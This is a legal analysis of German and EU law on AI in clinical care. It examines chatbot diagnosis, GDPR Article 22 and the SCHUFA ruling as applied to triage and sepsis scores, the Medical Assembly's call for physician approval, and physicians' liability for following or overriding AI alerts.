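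There are serious arguments against this result. The 2008 guidance was written with assistants without medical training in mind. Eichelberger mentioned in 2024 that some image-processing systems recognise malignant tissue at least as well as experienced physicians. If a program misses fewer abnormal lungs than a tired radiologist, the danger that justified the reservation has shrunk. Physicians already accept machine results that nobody checks individually. A laboratory analyser, for example, measures thousands of potassium levels a day, and technicians check only its calibration.

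The comparison with laboratory tests is inadequate, however, because a physician still has to interpret a potassium level, whereas the report on a normal X-ray already contains the interpretation. The argument from performance is better, but it supports changing the law. Meanwhile, a hospital can use the program to sort images, so that a radiologist reads the suspicious ones first and the apparently normal ones later. This gains speed for the sickest patients but loses most of the saving in specialist time. It also avoids a problem with insurers, who pay for a medical service only if a licensed person takes responsibility for it.

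### A chatbot that advises patients

A patient at home after an operation describes a fever and shivering to a chatbot. Without a physician's involvement, the chatbot replies that this could be sepsis and tells the patient to call an ambulance.

Whether a chatbot service counts as practising medicine under the Heilpraktiker Act depends first on what the chatbot does. General information about the signs of sepsis is not treatment, even when a program presents it. An individual diagnosis, or advice to wait until morning, fits the Act's definition much better because it requires medical expertise and can do harm if it is wrong. A program cannot commit a crime, but the people who run the service could, since the Act covers anyone who practises medicine commercially.

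A company would answer that it sells a product patients use to help themselves. A home blood glucose meter also gives a medical result without a physician, and nobody prosecutes its manufacturer. German law lets statutory insurers pay for digital health applications, which patients use on their own. Courts also cannot extend a criminal statute by analogy, and legislators in 1939 were thinking of human healers. These points make it unlikely that a company would be convicted over a certified device that stays within its intended purpose. They are weaker if the company promotes a general chatbot as a replacement for a visit to the doctor and nobody has assessed the chatbot for diagnosis. Hauck adds that German law on advertising medical treatment is an obstacle to treatment by "Dr. KI" alone.

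A hospital or practice has less freedom than a software company because it owes its patients treatment. It can let a chatbot collect a patient's medical history before an appointment, because a physician will check the answers. But only a physician may advise patients and decide on treatment, so a hospital cannot discharge a patient after surgery and leave all further advice to the chatbot.

The AI Act may leave a gap here as well. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A patient who uses a medical chatbot privately therefore has no oversight duties under Article 26, and possibly nobody else does either, unless the company that runs the service counts as its deployer. If the chatbot is high-risk, the design duties in Article 14 still apply to the provider, but there may be no trained person to use the stop button.

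### Whether Germany may demand more than the AI Act

A manufacturer whose program is allowed to report normal X-rays in one member state but not in Germany will ask whether the German rule is compatible with EU law. Under Article 24 of the MDR, member states may not refuse, prohibit or restrict the sale or putting into service of devices that comply with the regulation. Germany does not formally do this, since a hospital can buy and install ChestLink. "Putting into service" means making the device available to its final user, ready for use, for the first time, so it does not cover everything the hospital later does with it.

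The manufacturer can reply that nobody will buy a device whose main function is illegal. In a 2009 case about an Italian ban on towing trailers with motorcycles (C-110/05), the EU Court of Justice held that a ban on using a product can hinder trade as much as a ban on selling it. However, the Court accepted the Italian ban for reasons of road safety.

For medical devices, Article 1(15) of the MDR largely leaves this decision to national law. The regulation does not affect national law on the organisation, delivery or financing of health services and medical care. One example in the article is the requirement that "only certain health professionals or healthcare institutions may dispense or use certain devices". A rule that only a physician may diagnose pneumonia, whatever device is used, is close to that example. A duty to approve every output applies to the physician's conduct. One could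 object that it concerns how a device works and not who uses it, but the manufacturer does not have to change any code.

The AI Act has no equally clear clause. Recital 1 weighs against national restrictions on the use of AI, while Article 26(3) preserves deployers' other duties under national law. The manufacturer can also point to Article 2(11), which expressly lets member states adopt AI rules that are more favourable to workers. The Act has no such provision for patients, so the legislators may have meant to exclude stricter national rules in patients' favour. Under Recital 63, however, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU law or under national law compatible with EU law. The drafters evidently expected national law to prohibit some uses of systems that comply with the Act.

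The argument for applying German law is stronger as long as the rule is about medical practice. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act harmonise how people oversee a system, but they do not decide who may practise medicine. The Court of Justice has also allowed member states to reserve activities for particular professions. In *Mac Quen* (C-108/96, 2001), it allowed Belgium in principle to reserve certain eye examinations with instruments for ophthalmologists and exclude opticians. In 2009, it allowed Germany to reserve pharmacy ownership for pharmacists (C-171/07).

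These cases also limit the restriction, which must protect health and go no further than necessary. The decision in the Belgian case depended on how the authorities assessed the health risks at the time. If good studies showed that a program reports normal X-rays more safely than physicians do, Germany would find an absolute ban increasingly hard to defend.

If Germany adopted a new rule only for AI and the Court ruled that it fell within the field that the AI Act harmonises, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union would hardly help Germany justify the rule. That article lets a member state keep existing stricter rules for reasons such as public health if it notifies the Commission. It allows new ones only to protect the environment or the working environment, on the basis of new scientific evidence.

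German law may not apply to every service. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in C-115/24 that cross-border telemedicine is subject to the law of the member state where the provider is established. The case was about care from human professionals, so it is unclear whether a foreign company that provides only software can rely on the ruling.

### The Medical Assembly's demand for a physician's approval

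In May 2026 the German Medical Assembly, the annual meeting of delegates from the regional chambers, asked the legislature to require physician control of AI use by law. The motion by Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues, *Ärztliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz von KI* (2026), passed by 208 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Hospitals do not have to follow it, but the vote shows little disagreement within the profession about the principle.

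Under the resolution, hospitals and practices could use AI for diagnosis, treatment or prognosis only with qualified medical oversight. A responsible physician would have to check and approve every medical decision with immediate consequences for diagnosis or treatment. Autonomous AI decisions without this approval would be illegal. Patients could demand a physician's assessment at any time, including a second opinion without AI. The delegates also want AI systems to be easier to understand the more serious a decision's consequences are.

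The rule on approval would change little for the sepsis tool, because a physician already has to make the diagnosis and choose the treatment. But it would settle the dispute about normal X-rays and make it much harder to offer patients a diagnosis by chatbot alone.

The resolution asks for changes to both device law and SGB V. Germany can make a physician's approval a condition of payment in SGB V, since Article 1(15) of the MDR leaves the financing of care to national law. But a German transparency test that a certified device must pass before sale would conflict with Article 24 and with the Court's judgment in *Snitem*, so the delegates would have to seek that change at EU level.

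There are good reasons for the demand. Rheinisches Ärzteblatt's *KI in der Medizin* (2024) reports that Henn, who spoke at the same symposium as Eichelberger, argued for routine plausibility checks by people because users trust system results too much and programs can overlook unusual cases. Approval by a named physician also gives the patient someone to ask.

Taken literally, though, the resolution would forbid devices that have to act alone. An insulin pump may adjust the dose every few minutes, and an implanted defibrillator must respond to a dangerous heart rhythm within seconds. If such a device uses AI, no physician can approve each decision. The legislature would have to let physicians supervise the system instead, by approving its settings and limits in advance. Once it accepts this for an insulin pump, the makers of X-ray software will ask for the same treatment, and the legislature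 will have to justify any distinction by urgency rather than principle.

Requiring a physician's approval also fits badly with the new powers of nurses. A nurse who treats a patient independently under section 15a SGB V would need that approval if an AI tool contributed to the decision, but not if the nurse had reached the same decision without it. That could discourage nurses from using a tool that makes their work safer. Requiring approval from whoever may lawfully make the decision would avoid this and still exclude decisions by software alone.

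Approving the sepsis tool's outputs also does not help the patients it misses. The resolution's general demand for medical oversight could cover a regular search for missed cases, but the only concrete duty it contains is the release of decisions.

In a 2021 opinion, reprinted in the Bundesärztekammer's *Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the profession's own ethics commission accepted that physicians remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment. But it warned against placing the whole burden of introducing and using decision-support systems on individual physicians, and assigned a central role to those who approve the systems and run the institutions. Peter Bobbert, who signed the foreword to that volume, is also among the sponsors of the 2026 motion. The commission's warning and the motion are compatible if hospitals provide the time for proper checks, but the resolution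 contains no rule on staffing. In the X-ray example, a radiologist who spends two minutes on each of the 283 cleared images needs more than nine hours for every 1,000 X-rays.

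## Keeping a recommendation from becoming an automated decision

A hospital that cannot spare a radiologist for nine hours might have someone confirm the program's results with a click. Article 22 of the GDPR limits this practice. It has applied since May 2018, long before the AI Act's oversight duties begin, and it also covers software that is neither a medical device nor an AI system.

### What counts as an automated decision

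Article 22(1) GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), C-634/21, better known as SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) read this provision as a prohibition, so a patient does not have to object first. The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, the processing is solely automated, and the effect is serious enough.

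The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court interprets the word broadly. Under Recital 71, a decision may include a measure, so moving a patient to the back of a queue can be a decision even without a formal ruling. In the volume edited by Ruschemeier and Steinrötter, the philosopher Susanne Hahn questions whether algorithms decide anything. According to the editors' summary, Hahn attributes the decision to the people who choose to use the system. The law has a similar effect because it holds the hospital responsible for what its software does with patient data.

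Processing is solely automated if no person has real influence on the result before it affects the patient. This is true even if a nurse types in the pulse or a clerk hands over the printout.

An insurer's refusal to pay is a legal effect. Delayed or missed treatment will usually be a similarly significant effect. A sepsis alarm that only sends a nurse to the bedside probably has too little effect to meet the condition, but it would meet it if it ordered antibiotics by itself.

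A missing alarm can matter as well. Hahn gives the example of software that determines who is invited to a colonoscopy after a stool test, where a patient wrongly passed over may develop cancer. On the sepsis ward, if physicians and nurses see every patient on their rounds anyway, one could convincingly argue that nobody decides anything about a patient for whom the tool raises no alarm. That argument is much weaker if the hospital has cancelled the evening checks for patients without an alarm, because the tool then determines who goes unobserved.

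### The exceptions, and the stricter rule for health data

Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to state their view and to contest the decision.

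These exceptions alone are seldom enough for hospitals, because paragraph 4 adds a condition for health data. The patient must have explicitly consented to the processing under Article 9(2)(a), or a law must permit it for reasons of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

Hospitals normally process health data under Article 9(2)(h), on individual health care, a ground that paragraph 4 does not mention. Van Hövell (2026) explains in *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation* that this ground covers a physician's use of AI decision support. A hospital can therefore run the sepsis tool without asking for consent to the data processing as long as a physician decides. Once the output takes effect unchecked, Article 9(2)(h) no longer suffices.

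Paragraph 4 also does not mention the vital interests of patients who cannot consent. A patient in septic shock cannot agree to automated treatment, and if no representative agrees on their behalf, there is no emergency exception to rely on instead. An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose is easier to justify, since the patient can consent before first using it.

Consent must also be voluntary, and a patient offered automated triage now or a nurse in four hours hardly has a free choice. Even if the patient validly consents under the GDPR, German medical law still applies. Its rule reserving treatment for physicians requires more than a "human factor in the loop", as van Hövell puts it.

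### What private insurers may automate

Germany has used the exception for national law in section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG). The section lets an insurer decide automatically on benefits under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the request, or if the decision applies binding fee rules for medical treatment. If the insurer applies those fee rules and pays less than the patient claimed, it must let the patient have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision. It must tell the patient about these rights by the time it announces the reduced payment. Subsection 2 permits the use of health data in these decisions.

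Suppose a privately insured patient submits a bill for 3.5 times the basic rate. For most services, the fee schedule requires a written reason for anything above 2.3 times. Software that finds no reason on the bill and reimburses only 2.3 times the rate is applying a fee rule. But an employee should decide whether the treatment was necessary, because software that predicts this from the patient's record goes beyond the fee rules.

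It is debatable whether subsection 2 satisfies Article 22(4) of the GDPR, because settling private bills quickly is not obviously a matter of substantial public interest. The legislature relied on the public interest in affordable, functioning private health insurance. That interest may be enough to justify automated arithmetic under a fee schedule, but it would not justify much more. According to the CJEU, a national law of this kind must also protect people against errors and discrimination and cannot override the GDPR's general conditions for lawful processing.

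Section 37 concerns insurance contracts, so it does not cover the statutory insurance that most people in Germany have. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows public bodies, such as the statutory insurers, to issue fully automated decisions if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Neither provision lets a hospital automate treatment.

### When a score is already the decision

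SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the score to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman identified in the judgment as OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The Hessian data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

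The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU also found that treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not owe the borrower the information required for automated decisions, and the bank could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 now binds the credit agency as well as the lender.

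There are good reasons to apply this to clinical scores. A clinical risk score is also profiling, and a wrong sepsis score can do more harm than a refused loan. If the physicians on a ward almost always follow the score, the patient is in much the same position as the borrower.

The parallel is closest when another organisation produces the result. A teleradiology company might, for example, use a program like ChestLink to report normal chest X-rays and send the reports to family doctors. The doctors would almost always rely on these reports and could not find out how the program reached its findings. With the sepsis tool, by contrast, the hospital both runs the software and treats the patient, so it is responsible for both the score and the treatment, though it may need the manufacturer's help to explain the score.

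The main argument against extending SCHUFA to medicine is that physicians must examine patients themselves. A German bank may base its credit check on an agency's information without ever meeting the borrower, but a physician has to see the patient and may notice signs that the score does not include, such as mottled skin or confusion. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that SCHUFA rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. A court could not simply assume the same of physicians. If no such finding were required, every laboratory value that physicians take seriously would be an automated decision.

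The duty to examine the patient makes it more likely that staff judge independently, but it does not prove that they did. In SCHUFA, the banks were also formally free to ignore the score. The ruling should therefore apply to a clinical score when staff follow it without making their own assessment, but not when they examine the patient and agree with it.

A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that a program's recommendations have become automated decisions. If a program is right 98% of the time, a careful physician will agree with it in about 98% of cases. But most of the sepsis tool's alarms are false, so accuracy would not explain why a physician ordered antibiotics after nearly every one.

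### How an authority can recognise real review

The GDPR does not specify how much human involvement is enough. In their 2018 guidelines, the European data protection authorities call for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

In May 2024, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the German data protection authorities, issued guidance on AI under which a person deciding on a software proposal must have real discretion if the decision has legal effect. Merely formal participation is not enough under the guidance, and too few staff, time pressure and opaque software must not lead people to adopt results unchecked. The Hamburg data protection commissioner had already applied the SCHUFA judgment to AI that preselects patients for medical studies in December 2023, arguing that people who use such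 proposals need expertise and enough time to question them.

The Datenschutzkonferenz also does not want the person to base the decision mainly on the AI's proposal. Taken literally, that fits medicine badly, because a physician who has examined the patient may have good reason to give a well-tested score the most weight. It makes more sense as a ban on adopting proposals without assessing them. None of this guidance binds the courts, but an inspector following it would probably check how much time reviewers have, whether they can see the underlying data, whether they may depart from the output, and how often they do.

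In a hypothetical emergency department, a triage program proposes an urgency level for each new patient, and a nurse at the desk confirms or changes it. Monsees (2025), in *KI und Datenschutz*, uses triage as an example too, but there a physician checks the result so that it does not rest on AI alone. Under Article 22 GDPR, a nurse could also do this check.

| | Kiel | Ulm |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About three minutes with each patient | Ten seconds per proposal |
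| Underlying data | The patient, the vital signs and the reason for coming | A list of names and proposed levels |
| Authority | The nurse can change the level alone | The nurse has to call the shift leader first |
| Departures | 12% of proposals | None of 300 in a shift |

The nurse in Kiel does review the proposed levels, and changes six out of 50, for instance because a patient with nearly normal values looks grey and is sweating. An inspector should still read some of these changes, since a nurse who changed 12% of the levels at random would have the same rate. The hospital should also not set a target for how many levels are changed, because staff could meet it by changing correct proposals.

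In Ulm, 300 confirmations at ten seconds each take 50 minutes, which is long enough to read the names and levels but not to open the records. If the program is wrong in 2% of cases, it makes about six errors in 300. Even a nurse who noticed only half of the errors would complete a shift without changing anything only about once in 20 shifts. If an authority found no changes in a month, it could reasonably conclude that the program sets the urgency and the nurse only confirms it.

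The program's proposal is then the decision, as in SCHUFA. Because that decision uses health data, the Ulm hospital would need explicit consent or a special law, and it will have neither for most patients who arrive by ambulance. Reviewing the proposals as Kiel does would take 15 hours of work for 300 patients, or about two nurses for an entire eight-hour shift. The hospital could instead let the program order the queue only until a nurse has seen each patient. That reduces the program's influence, but a patient it wrongly puts last may still wait too long.

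### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a Digital Omnibus on data law, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. Article 22 would list the cases in which automated decisions are lawful, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Hospitals would gain little, because the proposal would not change the stricter rule for health data in paragraph 4.

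The change may not survive. The Council of the EU's first compromise text appeared to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the European digital rights network EDRi. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, still amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that Germany and seven other member states then asked for more time.

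The member states agreed on their negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies and mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations can start only when Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in Parliament after a split in the largest political group. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the current Article 22 applies.

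### Why a tool can pass one test and fail the other

Compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what happens to the individual patient, while compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act depends on what the tool's design allows people to do. If the triage program in Ulm has a clear display, flags missing values, accepts a changed level with one click and stops safely, the manufacturer could comply with Article 14. The hospital could still breach Article 22 by giving its nurses ten seconds, a bare list and a rule to call the shift leader. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the hospital would probably breach Article 26 as well, because its overseers lack authority and support. However, a notified body might find that a program which lets a nurse confirm 300 proposals without opening a record is not designed for effective oversight, especially if the manufacturer's own tests had shown nurses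 doing this.

Conversely, the sepsis tool would not meet Article 14 if it gave no sign that it had lost its connection to the laboratory and staff could not switch it off. Article 22 would still not prohibit its use if a physician examined every patient and decided on treatment independently, because there would be no automated decision.

The two provisions also differ on whether supervising the system is enough. A team that checks the triage program's error rate every month and can stop the program may satisfy Article 14 if the risk allows that form of oversight. This would not satisfy Article 22, because the program could still send a patient to the back of the queue without anyone considering that patient's case.

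## Following or overriding a recommendation

If a physician examines the patient after a sepsis alarm and then decides about antibiotics, Article 22 of the GDPR does not prohibit the decision, even if it is a bad one, because a human made it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that lets the physician disregard or override the alarm, but the standard for when to do so comes from German medical law, not from Article 14.

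### The specialist standard

Under section 630a(2) BGB, treatment must meet the generally accepted professional standards at the time, unless the parties agree otherwise. The courts measure this by the specialist standard, the care that a competent specialist in the field would have given. Care below that standard is an error in treatment (*Behandlungsfehler*).

The standard is objective, so a junior physician on night duty cannot plead inexperience. Physicians who know more than the average specialist must also use what they know. A physician who helped to test the sepsis tool and learned that it often fails after chemotherapy cannot excuse relying on it for such a patient by arguing that colleagues would have trusted it.

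Judges seldom have medical training, so the court appoints an expert from the physician's field. The expert explains what a careful specialist would have done, drawing on studies, clinical experience and the guidelines of medical societies. The judges must examine this opinion critically and form their own view. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that courts may not simply equate a guideline with the standard of care. A guideline may be out of date or may not fit the patient, and it does not replace the expert's opinion. A physician who departs from a guideline still needs a good medical reason.

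A standard can also exist without a guideline, an issue that arose in a hand injury case before the Higher Regional Court in Bamberg (OLG Bamberg, *Urteil v. 15.12.2025*, 2025). For example, a sepsis guideline that does not mention AI leaves open how a physician should respond to an AI alarm. The expert would then have to describe how careful specialists treat such alarms. As long as few hospitals use a tool, there may be no settled practice, and the expert would have to reason from the general rules for uncertain findings.

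Courts judge the physician by what a specialist could have known at the time. A blood result that arrives at 6 a.m. does not count against a decision made at 2 a.m., unless the physician should have ordered the test earlier. The same applies to what was known about the tool. If the manufacturer warns hospitals in March that the software misreads certain laboratory values, a physician who relied on those values in January is not at fault for doing so. A physician who relies on them in April probably is, as is a hospital that failed to pass on the warning.

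### What the physician has to do with an output

In a 1977 decision about a faulty anaesthesia machine, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that physicians cannot master every technical detail of their equipment. But it held that they must learn how the equipment works as far as is possible and reasonable, especially when a patient's life depends on it.

In its 2021 opinion, the Bundesärztekammer's ethics commission applies almost the same formula to decision-support tools. Physicians must know how to use and monitor the tool properly, and if they lack the technical knowledge, they must call in someone who has it. They do not have to understand the algorithm. The Bundesärztekammer's own 2025 statement adds that physicians must check that the device works and follow the manufacturer's maintenance instructions, for instance by installing updates.

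On a hospital ward, the IT department will install the updates, but the physician on duty still needs to know the tool's approved purpose and limits. For the sepsis tool in the earlier example, the physician needs to know that the manufacturer intends it only for adults, that about one alarm in seven is correct, and that it misses one sepsis case in five.

Both documents also require physicians to check the output for plausibility. The 2025 statement calls this indispensable because current systems work mainly from data. It argues that AI demonstrably solves common, fairly clear cases, but that the difficulty in diagnosis lies in spotting rare ones and telling similar diseases apart. It also warns that a black box can hide errors caused by poor training, or manipulation to favour a particular product.

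Neither document sets out the steps of such a check. For a sepsis alarm, a sensible version would take a few minutes at the bedside and in the record:

- whether the values belong to this patient and are recent;
- whether the patient belongs to a group for which the manufacturer intends the tool;
- whether the alarm fits what the physician sees and measures;
- whether something else, such as pain or bleeding, could explain the values.

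If the AI's output and the clinical picture differ, the physician has to find out why, for example by repeating the lactate test, taking blood cultures or calling a senior colleague. German courts are stricter with physicians who fail to obtain necessary findings than with those who misinterpret the findings they have. Symptoms are often ambiguous, so a defensible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong is usually not a treatment error. But it is a treatment error to omit a test that any careful specialist would have ordered, and the omission can make the patient's claim easier to prove. A physician who dismisses an alarm without seeing the patient is therefore in a much weaker legal position than one who examines the patient and draws the wrong conclusion.

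After an AI tool makes a recommendation, the physician must still decide independently. According to the Bundesärztekammer's ethics commission, a tool can undermine this when physicians adopt its diagnosis without checking it, stop reacting to warnings after too many of them, or, partly to protect themselves, order invasive tests because of an unlikely finding. A physician who gives antibiotics after every alarm for fear of being sued is not deciding independently, and exposes patients to side effects without a medical reason.

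### One patient and four outcomes

No published German judgment appears to deal with a physician who followed or overrode an AI recommendation. The closest is the Federal Court of Justice's 2006 *Robodoc* decision, on a robot that helped surgeons implant artificial hips. Katzenmeier, in *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens*, notes that the robot was not autonomous. The cases below therefore apply the general rules on errors in treatment.

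A 67-year-old man had bowel surgery two days ago. At two in the morning his pulse is 115 and his temperature 38.3 °C, and the tool raises an alarm. Either an infection or the operation could explain these values.

In the first case, the patient has sepsis and the physician follows the alarm. The physician finds him confused and with mottled skin, takes blood cultures and starts antibiotics at once, which is good treatment. If the physician had ordered the antibiotics from another ward without opening the patient's record, the diagnosis would have been just as correct. But the record might note a severe penicillin allergy, and not checking it would have been an error even if the pharmacy happened to send a different drug. An unharmed patient could not claim compensation, but the treatment would still have fallen below the standard of care.

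In the second case he has sepsis and the physician overrides the alarm. The physician finds him alert, with warm hands and a normal lactate value, and learns that he missed his last dose of painkillers. The physician gives the painkiller, withholds antibiotics and asks the nurse to check him every hour. At five his blood pressure falls, and the physician starts treatment for sepsis. A court would probably find no error, provided the expert confirms that a careful specialist could have waited given these findings. Staying in the duty room because the last six alarms were false would have been an error. Six false alarms do not make the seventh less likely to be right, so the seventh justifies an examination as much as the first did.

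In the third case, the patient does not have sepsis, but the physician follows the alarm and the antibiotics damage his kidneys. Following the alarm was not an error if the examination left real doubt and a specialist would have treated him on the same findings. The physician must still review the treatment when the cultures come back negative, because having good reason to start antibiotics does not justify continuing them unnecessarily for a week. It would be an error to treat the patient only because the screen showed "Possible sepsis" if he was plainly well.

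The cause of the false alarm can matter too. If another patient's lactate value triggered it and the value on the screen did not match the record, the physician should have noticed. The physician could not have noticed a hidden software fault that distorted the calculation if everything visible fitted sepsis. Katzenmeier holds that relying on an autonomous system with an undetectable fault does not breach section 630a(2). For certified devices, the Bundesärztekammer's ethics commission also rules out liability for faults that the physician could not have recognised with due care.

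In the fourth case, the patient does not have sepsis and the physician overrides the alarm. The physician appears to have been right, but may have had no good reason for the decision. Suppose the patient's pulse is fast because he is bleeding internally. The alarm was wrong about sepsis, but the values that triggered it were signs of real danger. A physician who ruled out sepsis and then did not look for another cause has made an error, even though the override was correct.

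The result cannot settle any of these cases, because the physician owes careful treatment, not a cure. Even faultless care leads to all four outcomes, as an example with invented figures shows. The tool in the earlier example raised 114 alarms, 16 of them for patients with sepsis. Suppose a physician examines all 114 patients and repeats their lactate tests. The findings are reassuring for 70 of the 98 patients without sepsis, but also for 2 of the 16 who have it. The physician treats everyone whose findings are not reassuring and keeps monitoring the others.

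| | Patient has sepsis | Patient does not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Physician follows the alarm | 14 | 28 |
| Physician overrides the alarm | 2 | 70 |

The physician is wrong about 30 patients, but none of these results proves an error. Two of the 72 patients with reassuring findings have sepsis. The court would ask the expert whether that risk is low enough to withhold antibiotics while nurses keep checking the patient, because this is a medical question.

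### A tool that is more accurate than the physician

Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Arztgespräch per Chatbot?* (2026) reports that AI models did better than physicians in tests ranging from diagnosis to the treatment plan. It may then seem odd for physicians to check a tool that is more accurate than they are. If their opinion always prevails, even a better tool can never improve on their results.

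Suppose a tool judges correctly whether a mole is malignant in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a physician does so in 900. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 855 cases and both are wrong in 5. They disagree in the other 140. The tool is right in 95 of those, or about two in three, and the physician is right in 45.

Always following the physician would give 900 correct results, and always following the tool 950. Taking a tissue sample whenever they disagree would give 995 correct results if the sample always showed the right diagnosis, and would require 140 samples. The duty to examine further when the tool's output and the clinical picture differ makes sense even if the tool is better, because the physician notices some of its mistakes. The benefit shrinks if both misjudge the same difficult moles, or if the physician sees the tool's answer first and tends to agree with it.

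A physician who considers a mole harmless should not simply overrule a well-tested tool that classifies it as suspicious, because the disagreement is a reason to investigate. But the law cannot sensibly require a physician to repeat everything the tool has done. If good studies have tested the tool on similar patients, the physician can concentrate on whether the input was correct and on what the tool does not take into account, such as the patient's history, other illnesses and appearance.

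The problem is harder when physicians lack the expertise to check the tool. Eichelberger gives the example of a general practitioner who wants a suspicious patch of skin assessed. If the practitioner refers the patient to a dermatologist who negligently misses the cancer, the practitioner can normally rely on the specialist and is not at fault. A practitioner who uses a skin cancer app instead is personally treating the patient and, according to the talk, does not have this protection. Practitioners would therefore be well advised to choose the dermatologist even if the app were better, and patients would go without the better method purely because of liability.

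In the volume edited by Ruschemeier and Steinrötter, Eichelberger considers the question more open and argues against categorically denying physicians this protection when they rely on AI. The suggested solution is again certification. Until the law changes, practitioners should assume that they are responsible for an app's misdiagnosis to the extent that a careful physician could have recognised it. If they cannot judge the skin change at all, they should refer the patient, because German law expects physicians who work outside their own field to meet the standard of the field they enter.

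The Bundesärztekammer's ethics commission wants physicians to check a recommendation more carefully the less they can understand how it came about. But when a tool gives a score without explaining it, they have less to check. They can make up for this by gathering independent findings and knowing how the tool performed in studies.

The law should also demand more checking when the possible harm is greater. An unexplained alarm that sends a physician to the bedside does little damage if it is wrong. The ethics commission describes a much more dangerous use, in which a tool predicts a poor outcome for a cancer patient and physicians therefore switch from curative to palliative care. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the prediction and may reinforce it if the case is used as training data. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not expose such a mistake. An unexplained score should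 never be the main reason for such a decision, however accurate the tool appears.

A stricter view would make the user liable for the unpredictability of AI as such. Katzenmeier attributes this view to Herbert Zech, among others, and rejects it because liability in German medical law depends on fault, and a physician who could not have detected the AI's mistake is not at fault. Eichelberger adds that human helpers are also unpredictable, yet their mistakes are not automatically the physician's fault. These arguments are convincing for the physician's own duty of care. They do not settle who should bear the loss when nobody was careless, which is a matter for the rules on liability.

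Checking also depends on skills that physicians may lose. The 2025 statement calls for medical training to preserve enough knowledge that does not depend on AI, and the ethics commission fears that physicians who routinely use such tools may never gain the experience needed to correct them. In *Anforderungen an den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz im Gesundheitswesen aus ärztlicher Sicht*, a motion to the 2025 Medical Assembly, the Bundesärztekammer's board expected AI to partly take over some physicians' tasks. The more AI does, the less realistic it is to assume that every physician could still do these tasks unaided. The specialist standard follows what competent specialists can do, so it could decline along with their skills unless hospitals and medical schools maintain those skills.

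### When not using a tool becomes an error

Physicians may choose among medically acceptable methods, a principle that German lawyers call freedom of therapy. Whether they may decide against an AI tool depends on how well established the tool is.

A tool that is not yet part of the standard is a new method (*Neulandmethode*). Physicians do not have to use new methods, but they may, since otherwise medicine could not progress, and section 630a(2) lets the parties agree to depart from the accepted standard. Under the *Robodoc* decision, the physician must first weigh the expected benefits and the known and suspected drawbacks against those of standard treatment. As Eichelberger explains in the volume by Ruschemeier and Steinrötter, the physician must repeat this assessment whenever there is reason to and monitor the treatment more closely than usual.

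Once a tool has become standard, physicians may generally still choose another standard method. According to the Bundesärztekammer's ethics commission, however, not using a tool that evidence shows to be superior is a breach of duty if the science is largely undisputed and the great majority of experts favour the tool, especially because it carries less risk or offers better chances of recovery. The commission also considers what can reasonably be expected of the physician, given factors such as the tool's purchase price.

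Katzenmeier may go somewhat further and does not mention a broad consensus as a condition. On this view, physicians may already have to justify not using available AI if it is safer than human action. Eichelberger is more cautious, holding that physicians owe what is possible and reasonable in the situation, not the best conceivable treatment, so they need not buy every new device. They may, however, have to tell the patient that a better treatment is available elsewhere.

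The three positions differ less if one separates buying a tool from using one the hospital already has. The cost of buying and running the software can excuse a small hospital for years, and German courts accept that such hospitals do not have the same equipment as a university hospital. That excuse does not cover a physician who switches off an installed and proven tool out of dislike. Eichelberger notes that failing to use available medical equipment is often an error, and sometimes a gross one. A duty to use AI will therefore probably arise first in hospitals that have already bought it.

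Good test results alone do not create such a duty. According to the 2025 statement, prospective controlled studies that measure the success of treatment are particularly informative. A sepsis tool may recognise more cases than physicians do without saving more patients, for instance because the alarms come too late or cause physicians to neglect other patients. For tools that are medical devices, the ethics commission considers certification a minimum requirement for becoming standard. It also treats the recommendations of the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what statutory insurance covers, as an indication of whether a tool is standard. A general chatbot has no certification for diagnosis, so doing well in a test does not by itself make it an error for a physician not to consult one.

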